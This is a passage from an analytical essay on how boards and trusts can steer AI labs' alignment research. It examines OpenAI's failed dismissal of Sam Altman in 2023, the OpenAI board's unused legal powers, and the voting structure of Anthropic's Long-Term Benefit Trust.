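This objection is partly right. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon's definition of authority, in which workers accept a boss's authority when they let the boss choose what they do, within a range of actions they find acceptable. Inside that range, the boss doesn't need a threat. A chief executive also carries out many of the board's instructions because that is part of the job, so the chief executive in the compute model, who gives up only what the threat of dismissal can force, is an unusually difficult case. A board that clearly asks for more alignment research may get more than 20 − √D.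 It is less likely to get a tenfold increase that the chief executive believes will make the company lose its lead.

When a manager and a researcher do disagree, the manager has an advantage over a board because replacing one researcher usually costs much less than replacing a chief executive. If it costs the manager only 1 in the model's units, the researcher can hold back only one point, so the same formula gives the manager much tighter control than the board has. Managers lose much of this advantage with a star researcher whom a rival would hire immediately and whose colleagues might follow.

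Managers also see their staff every day and can correct a small departure from the plan before it grows. A board that meets quarterly learns of a refused request for compute only after the experiment should have run, if it learns of it at all. Aghion and Tirole observed that directors who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to approve them.

The manager typically also understands the work, while directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from the superior's may withhold information for fear that the superior would use it to overrule the subordinate's proposal. The more the chief executive and the directors disagree about alignment research, the less the directors can rely on the chief executive to tell them about it.

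Finally, managers have many sanctions short of dismissal. They can refuse a request, move someone to another project or withhold a bonus. They can also reverse a decision. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A board can overturn decisions too, but only those it knows about, and it must act through a chief executive who may stall.

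Lesser sanctions would strengthen a board considerably. If the board lost only 4 by withholding a bonus, the chief executive would have to offer 18% to avoid that sanction. But the sanction must also hurt the chief executive more than giving up the compute does, and a bonus may mean little to someone who thinks that compute will decide which company leads the industry.

The objection therefore holds where the board's position resembles a manager's. The directors would need frequent figures they could trust, sanctions that deter the chief executive without endangering the company, and a replacement whom staff and investors would accept. They have some control over the last of these. *Changing of the Guards* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang, 2018) found that American companies with succession plans had less uncertainty when the chief executive changed, learned faster about the chief executive's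 ability, and based dismissals mainly on information about the company itself. A mission-lock body planning for succession would have to find out what each candidate thinks about alignment research. In the model, replacing the even chance of a successor who wants 2% with a known successor who wants 20% cuts D from 187 to 25 and raises the present chief executive's offer from 6.3% to 15%.

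## The dismissal of Sam Altman and what it cost

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the directors had chosen a replacement but had not made sure she would defend their decision. Within five days, they had appointed two interim chief executives, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and Altman was back. The episode is the best available evidence of what a mission-lock body can lose by using its removal power at a leading AI lab.

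### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three were independent directors without shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre. A majority was four votes, so removing Altman against his and Brockman's wishes required Sutskever and all three independent directors.

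Sutskever had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left for unrelated reasons and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". So for most of that year, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but probably not the votes.

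The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

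On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research.

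Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that one of the directors should have called him first, and that he could not get clear answers from them afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to take on OpenAI's staff, according to documents shown in court and reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

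That weekend, OpenAI's directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati, meanwhile, had sided with Altman, and Fortune (2023) reported that she moved to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

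On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Nearly 500 had signed when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted it. By the end of the day the number was 747 out of 770, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

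Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

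### What the directors were trying to do

Bret Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of these events, and OpenAI (2023) announced in December that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents.

According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman had led to his dismissal. The directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. They had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had expected the change to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require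 them to remove him.

This is useful evidence, though not neutral. The committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board that existed because Altman had returned, and OpenAI did not release the full report. But according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Bret Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith. A review meant only to vindicate Altman would be unlikely to include that finding. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter the new board, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

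The former directors also speak of lost trust, but they tie it more closely to safety. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour in which Altman lacked candour and resisted the board's oversight. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists a release of GPT-4 in India among the directors' warning signs. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

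These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can lose confidence in a chief executive over a misleading answer about a safety review without believing that the model was dangerous. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about "product safety or security", but that phrase does not obviously cover a fear close to the one Toner and McCauley described, that the board could no longer find out whether OpenAI was following safety procedures. If they are right, the dismissal had more to do with the mission than OpenAI's summary suggests.

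Neither account describes the dismissal as an attempt to redirect research. The complaints were about candour, oversight and management, and none was about the Superalignment team's compute. Two came closer to the direction of research. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati had written in 2022 that constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects was causing chaos, but she later testified that her concerns were entirely about management. A merger with Anthropic could have changed OpenAI's research a great deal, but the idea came up only after the dismissal, and nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that the directors had it in mind when they voted.

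The testimony has its own weaknesses. Witnesses were recalling events two or more years old in a bitter lawsuit. Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But his testimony was unflattering to Altman and to himself, which makes it easier to believe. The jury's verdict does little to show whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but his claims were about breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors did not have to decide that question.

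The episode is therefore strong evidence of the harm a dismissal can cause, but not direct evidence of whether a dismissal could have moved compute to alignment research. It gives some support to premise 3, that a threat of dismissal is credible only against large and visible failures. The directors finally acted because of what they saw as sustained deception by the chief executive, and they did not foresee the harm. If they had, they would presumably have needed an even more serious reason.

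### What it cost the directors and the company

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Such departures weaken a mission-lock body, because the directors who leave are the ones who were willing to use its power. In March 2024 the new board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and added three new members.

The dismissal did achieve a few things. Altman spent more than three months off the board while outside lawyers examined his conduct. The new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a committee on mission and strategy. These measures might help directors learn about problems sooner, but none of them determines how much compute any line of research receives.

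The dismissal harmed OpenAI less than people might assume, although the danger was serious for a few days. Customers looking for a fallback approached Anthropic and its competitor Cohere, investors considered suing, and other companies tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match their salaries. Murati asked Nadella for a statement of support to help keep researchers from leaving for rivals. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale resumed once Altman was back. Investors completed it by mid-February 2024, perhaps two months late, at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

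The company avoided greater damage because the directors backed down. If they had held out, they would have learned how many of the 747 signers would actually quit. Signing a letter carries little risk when almost everyone else has signed and the signers expect to win, and for a while the directors were prepared to test the threat. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". But Microsoft's offer had made the threat credible in the sense used in premise 3. Employees who left would still have had jobs, colleagues they knew and a partner with plenty of chips, so they had much less to lose by quitting.

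In the model of the bargain over compute, D is the harm that a dismissal does to the body that carries it out. At OpenAI, most of this harm would have come if the directors had persisted, and they disagreed about how bad it would have been. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more bluntly than that. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was definitely no.

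Their disagreement affects the claim that removal power gives no control without unacceptable losses. A director who believes that a lab is about to do grave harm may see its collapse as a small loss or even a gain, so D is low and the threat of dismissal is strong. But one such director cannot dismiss a CEO alone. In November 2023 all four votes were necessary, so the strength of the board's threat effectively depended on the most reluctant of the four, and Sutskever was not prepared to lose the company.

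A failed dismissal also makes later threats less believable, because a chief executive who has watched a board back down knows how much a dismissal would hurt the board. Employees and investors learned, too, that a united threat to leave could reverse a board's decision within days.

The lesson can also be read the other way. Altman might once have assumed that no board would dare to dismiss him, and afterwards he knew that one had. That knowledge would matter more if the four directors who dismissed him were still on the board, but three had left. The lesson may also apply mainly to Altman, because employees might not rally in the same way around a successor who had neither founded the company nor built such a following. D would then be lower.

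### What happened to the alignment research

Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. People familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to it and no part in directing it after November 2023, contrary to some reports that he was leading the team remotely.

The team thus lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Five of Kahn's sources said its shortage of chips then grew worse, while a sixth said the team had been short of them from the start. Even if the sixth is right, the dismissal may have removed the person best placed to end the shortage.

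The timing of Leike's complaint about compute fits the majority's account better. He resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote only of "the past few months", which would put the worst of the shortage in early 2024. He added that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. At least six more safety researchers had left other teams in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

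Altman and Brockman answered Leike with a statement on safety that put much more weight on testing the models then under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. This shifted the research portfolio away from long-horizon alignment research. Pachocki, one of those who had left on the day of Altman's dismissal, later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

The failed dismissal probably contributed to all this, since it took away the team's best advocate just as the competition for chips was getting harder. But the directors were not solely responsible. Chips were scarce throughout the company, and demand for its products was growing. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and Leike and Altman might have fallen out over priorities in any case. The episode is still some of the clearest evidence for premise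 4, that carrying out the threat can damage the research the body wanted to protect.

The damage came partly from Sutskever's two roles. He was the team's advocate inside the company and one of the directors who tried to remove its chief executive, so when the attempt failed, the team lost him as both advocate and director. A board made up entirely of outsiders would not have exposed a research team in the same way, but it would have known less about what the team needed.

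The research might have fared worse if the directors had won. Most of the staff could have gone to Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared such a move and expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Under cross-examination she said that massive computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If so, some alignment research could survive the loss of a rich partner. But Sutskever said in the same trial that without funding "there is no big computer", and the work that the Superalignment team had planned surely needed one.

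### Why the dismissal failed

The directors' own mistakes are the most obvious explanation. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying important parties, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. Sutskever's memo relied largely on what Murati had told him. In it he suggested that the directors talk to several other people, such as Bob McGrew, but he later did not know whether anyone had. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

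The board could not rely on its chosen successor either. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would have made the decision legitimate.

The board also said little about its reasons. Neither Nadella nor Shear got an explanation that satisfied him, and the employees' letter, quoted by Fortune (2023), accused the directors of failing to provide evidence. If poor preparation was the whole problem, a better-prepared board could fix it by interviewing witnesses itself, securing a successor willing to defend the decision in public, and publishing its reasons on the day of the dismissal. D would fall, perhaps by a lot, and so would the size of the shortfall that a chief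 executive could get away with.

Murati's conduct makes that hard to accept in full. She had supplied much of the evidence and knew the reasons better than almost anyone. During the crisis she told Altman by text that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", yet she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. She stood by her criticisms years later, when Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her complaint that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. But she said her aim was to get Altman to lead clearly, which is very different from wanting him removed. If knowing all the reasons did not persuade her to back the dismissal, a longer press release might not have persuaded most of her colleagues.

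Careful preparation also has risks. Anyone the directors consulted might have warned Altman, and Sutskever was convinced that a warning would be enough to stop them. Telling Microsoft in advance might have spared them Nadella's anger, but it might also have given him an extra week to prepare his offer to the staff. Directors can reduce this risk by investigating early and quietly, as they would any serious complaint, but they cannot consult everyone who matters and still keep the investigation secret.

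A second possibility is that employees were protecting their money. Thrive and its partners planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, possibly more. If the 770 current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real distribution must have been very uneven, and some of the sellers were former employees or investors. People with that much at stake had a reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty.

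Money helps to explain how the letter gained the support of 97% of the workforce in a day, but it cannot have been everyone's reason for signing. Sutskever, who had far more at stake than most, testified that he was not worried about losing his shares, and Campbell signed out of concern for safety. A better-prepared board could wait until no share sale was pending, or get the buyers to commit in advance. But it could do little about employees' financial interest, because those who hold shares lose when the company's value falls. If the shares traded publicly, employees would see a dismissal's effect on the price almost at once.

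The remaining explanation is that the power to dismiss a CEO is weaker than it looks. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but their legal right extended only to his job. It did not oblige employees to work for his successor or Microsoft to stay out of the dispute. Once Microsoft offered to hire all the employees, the directors were left in charge of a company that might soon have had almost no staff.

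American boards force out dozens of chief executives a year, and very few of those boards face a revolt by nearly the whole staff. The power to fire a chief executive fails when employees are loyal to the person dismissed, can easily find work elsewhere, and have a wealthy partner ready to hire them together. All of that was true of OpenAI in 2023. A board in the same position would need to weaken those conditions before it acted, for instance by getting its main partner to agree not to hire the staff as a group, or by winning over the senior researchers whom others would follow. The partner would be hard to persuade if it had no reason to want the chief executive gone.

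The revolt came quickly because the directors had prepared poorly, and the share sale helps to explain why it was nearly unanimous. The directors could not wait for tempers to cool, mainly because each day of delay made it more likely that employees would start accepting Microsoft's offer.

Preparation would also help a board less in a dispute over research than in one over honesty. Suppose a board could prove, with a dated record of every refused request, that alignment researchers were getting 2% of the compute instead of the promised 20%. Its case would be far better documented than the one against Altman. But the Superalignment team had about 25 members in a company of more than 700, and most of the other research teams wanted the same chips. Many people on those teams could believe the evidence and still prefer the chief executive who had given them the chips.

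## Whether dismissal was the only power OpenAI's board had

In 2023, the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman also had the legal power to give him orders, assign part of his job to someone else, or set the alignment budget themselves. So Premise 1 of the argument, that a mission-lock body's main powers are over who holds office, was not legally true of that board. When Mowshowitz called hiring and firing the board's only real power, he must have meant that its other powers would not work against a chief executive who resisted them.

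### What the law lets a board do

OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation. Under section 141(a) of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. Section 141(j) applies the same rule to corporations without stockholders, such as nonprofits. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a commentary for law students, calls this power plenary, or complete. The state's guide for the public, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, lists long-term plans and strategies among the board's decisions, along with hiring and firing executives. Giving a research programme a fifth of the company's compute for four years would easily count as a long-term plan.

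Nearly all boards leave the running of the organisation to its officers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers rather than managing the organisation itself, and that one of its most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, the Mendocino Voice reported, but on this point he was describing ordinary practice. Boards still have other powers, and this practice helps explain why they seldom use them.

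The law firm Foley & Lardner explained that the nonprofit was the ultimate parent of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that held the business. It could raise money from investors and sell products, but its contracts capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit controlled it through a wholly owned subsidiary that served as the company's manager. An order from the board about compute would therefore have passed through the manager to the executives who ran the business, led by Altman.

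Investors could not easily have challenged such an order. When OpenAI first took their money, it told them that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Delaware's courts also follow the business judgment rule, so they do not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and act carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that OpenAI's directors could put humanity's interests first to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. But it was discussing whether the board could let the company be destroyed, a much more drastic step than moving some chips to alignment research.

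### The steps short of dismissal

The directors had at least eight other options. The last column covers only what is publicly known about the period before the dismissal.

| Step | What it needed | Evidence that the board tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the research budget | A majority, figures that separate alignment from other research, and executives who keep to the budget | None known |
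| Order a share of compute for alignment research | A majority, a precise amount and schedule, and executives who carry out the order | None known |
| Demand regular reports | Time to read them and honest managers | Directors received information about safety processes, but Toner called it inaccurate |
| Hire its own staff | A majority, money, and access to records and employees | None known |
| Set up a research committee | A majority, and directors with enough time and expertise | None known |
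| Add directors | A majority and acceptable candidates | Yes, but the directors could not agree |
| Warn the chief executive formally | Agreement on the complaint and readiness to act on it | Complaints, but no known formal warning |
| Take away some of the chief executive's powers | A majority and another executive willing to use them | None known |

A vote on the annual budget would have been the most ordinary of these steps, but it would have given the board little control. Executives reset allocations every quarter, so the board could have approved a generous annual figure for a team and never learned that the team received less. A direct order to give the team a fixed amount of compute would have been harder to ignore, but the directors would still have needed records of what the team used.

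A committee could have followed these decisions more closely. Under Delaware law, the board of a corporation founded since July 1996 can give almost all of its authority to a committee of as few as one director. OpenAI's board could have put Toner and McCauley in charge of the alignment budget, for example. But ruling on compute every quarter, and handling requests in between, would have demanded much more of their time. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

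Staff who worked for the board could have done much of this. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, so the directors could have hired an engineer to read the compute records or a lawyer to question executives. The board that took over after Altman's return similarly commissioned WilmerHale's review. The old board had the same power but apparently made little use of it. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported from Toner's deposition that the directors had not pulled Altman's or Brockman's personnel files.

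Altman testified that the dismissal completely shocked him. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further (Lopatto and Field, 2026). If he was telling the truth, he had received no warning that his job was at risk. A formal warning might have changed his behaviour without a dismissal, but it would also have carried the risk that made Sutskever keep his memo from Altman.

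The most promising alternative to firing Altman was to take away part of his authority. Under section 142 of the Delaware Code, a company's officers have the duties that its bylaws or a board resolution give them. The four directors could have voted to put Sutskever in charge of a fixed reserve of compute for alignment research. As co-head of the Superalignment team, he would have needed little help to use it well. Employees would have kept their chief executive and probably their share sale, so a revolt on the scale of November 2023 seems very unlikely.

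This plan needed the same four votes as the dismissal. It also needed the executives who ran the compute budget to respect the reserve when other teams ran short, even though Altman still controlled those executives' careers. There is no public sign that the directors considered it. That is not surprising, because their main complaint was that they could not trust Altman, and giving Sutskever compute would not have resolved it.

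### What the directors say they were not told

Most of the steps in the table required reliable information, and the former directors say that Altman kept it from them. Toner gave her fullest account on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, in May 2024. She said the directors did not know in advance that OpenAI was launching ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

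Two years later she repeated the ChatGPT story under oath, testifying that she learned of the launch from screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, described a stronger reaction, testifying that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the launch. That cannot be literally true, since Altman was on the board. Zilis was also not a neutral witness. Musk is the father of her children, his lawyers called her, and some of her answers differed from those in her earlier deposition. But the two women agree on the main fact, and if Zilis is right, the board at least complained.

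The launch mattered a great deal to the research portfolio. Altman testified that after ChatGPT it became clear that OpenAI would need far more compute, both for research and for the models the public was using. The directors had no chance to discuss this beforehand. A company does not have to consult its board about every release, and executives may not have foreseen how popular this one would be. The safety processes are a more serious matter, because checking them was part of the directors' job.

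When PYMNTS, a business news site, asked OpenAI about Toner's podcast interview, the company referred the site to an earlier statement. Altman answered some of the complaints at the trial. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings". He said he had held the Startup Fund only temporarily and never received money from it. He was the only executive without shares in OpenAI, and anyone else holding the fund would have faced a worse tax bill. This explains why he held the fund, but not why the directors were unaware of it.

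Asking for more reports might not have helped. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that there were growing doubts about whether it was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company. Delaware expects directors to read critically what managers give them, but they need something to compare it with. Safety reports are especially hard to check. Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe. Compute use is easier to check, because computers can log how many hours each team's jobs ran. Directors with their own technical staff could have checked those logs without trusting Altman, if the staff had access to them.

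### The deadlock over empty seats

Adding directors was the only alternative the board seriously attempted. In 2023 the board shrank from nine members to six when Zilis, investor Reid Hoffman and former congressman Will Hurd left for separate reasons. The remaining six could not agree on replacements.

Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors at a meeting decides, so with all six present, a candidate for a board seat needed four votes. Three directors were company insiders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three were independent, so if each group voted together, neither could fill a seat. Both groups had reason to hold out, because three new directors could determine who controlled the board.

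A single departure could also have settled it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He testified that he thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and at one point supported doing so. Field and Lopatto reported evidence that Altman had told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign. That director denied saying so.

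If Toner had left, the board would have had five members, and the insiders would have had the three votes needed to fill all four empty seats without any independent director's support. The independent directors therefore had reason to fear that if they waited, they would lose their remaining powers, including the power to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever's change of sides gave the three independent directors a fourth vote, which was enough to fill the board's three vacant seats as well as to dismiss Altman. With three sympathetic new directors, they would have had seven votes out of nine and could have lost two and still had a majority. They could then have ordered reports, created a committee or warned Altman from a much safer position. But finding suitable people takes time and is hard to do in secret. Unless all the directors agree in writing, Delaware's default rules require a meeting, so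 Altman and Brockman would probably have learned of the plan before the new directors took their seats. The plan also depended on Sutskever's vote, and he changed sides again within days of the dismissal.

### Whose cooperation each power needs

With four votes, the directors could have hired a law firm, formed a committee, appointed new directors or changed Altman's duties, and he could not have vetoed any of it. A common-sense defence of premise 1, that dismissal was the board's only legal power that did not depend on the chief executive's cooperation, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

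The defence is stronger as a claim about results. Each of those steps would have left Altman in charge of the people who had to carry it out. He could have delayed access to records, stalled an order about compute for months, or told executives that product launches came first. Dismissal ended his authority as soon as the directors voted. Altman testified that he warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop.

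Even so, the weaker powers could have made dismissal more effective. If the board had ordered Altman in writing to give the Superalignment team a fixed number of chips each quarter, a shortfall that only specialists could recognise would have become open disobedience. That would have eased the limit in premise 3, because even a modest failure would have been visible against a set amount and deadline. Directors would also have had more reason to act, because a board that doesn't enforce one order can expect executives to ignore the next. The order would still have needed independent checks against relabelling.

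Dismissal also needs cooperation, though from different people, as the staff revolt showed. After the vote, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Altman still had influence over those employees despite losing his authority over them. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Foley & Lardner concluded that legal control is different from actual power, and that Altman had the actual power. This applies more to the dismissal than to the milder steps. Reserving compute for alignment research required perhaps a handful of executives to comply, while replacing Altman required hundreds of employees and OpenAI's largest investor to accept a decision that many of them had strong reasons to oppose. As CEO, Altman could obstruct his dismissal less than he could obstruct the board's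 other powers, but dismissal required the most cooperation from everyone else.

The lesser powers would therefore have been the better choice against a chief executive who disliked an order but would obey it. Nothing on the public record shows that the board ever gave Altman a clear order about alignment compute, so there is no way to know whether he would have obeyed one he disliked.

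## Choosing directors as a way to influence research

A lab whose leaders already want alignment research does not need orders from its board to do it. A mission-lock body can use its appointment power to put such people in charge, but it chooses only the directors. The directors choose and oversee a chief executive, who appoints the research managers, who divide the compute among teams. The body's preference for long-horizon alignment research therefore affects experiments only if it carries through three rounds of appointments.

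Anthropic keeps its trustees at that distance deliberately. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the structure for "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. A single quarterly compute budget is not a key juncture, although several years of budgets might together amount to one.

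### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, with very different votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
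| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and the November share sale left that right in place, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But the sale strengthened the founders, whose share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,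 2026).

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, a bare majority. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one of those four seats has additional approval requirements. The employees' Class E shares may be involved, since they carry votes on a few special matters. If anyone outside the trust can refuse a candidate for that seat, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

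An empty seat has the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the directors as of October 7, before the share sale. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi.

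That left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a tied vote on whether to double the alignment budget. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. Anthropic may have changed the rule when it went public, since loops expected another amendment just before the sale. If the rule survives, the trust loses its majority whenever one of its seats is empty.

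The trust also had a vacancy when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, with four of its five positions filled. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She therefore learns of candidates in advance and has time to object, though the notice doesn't give her a veto.

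### What the published trust agreement changed

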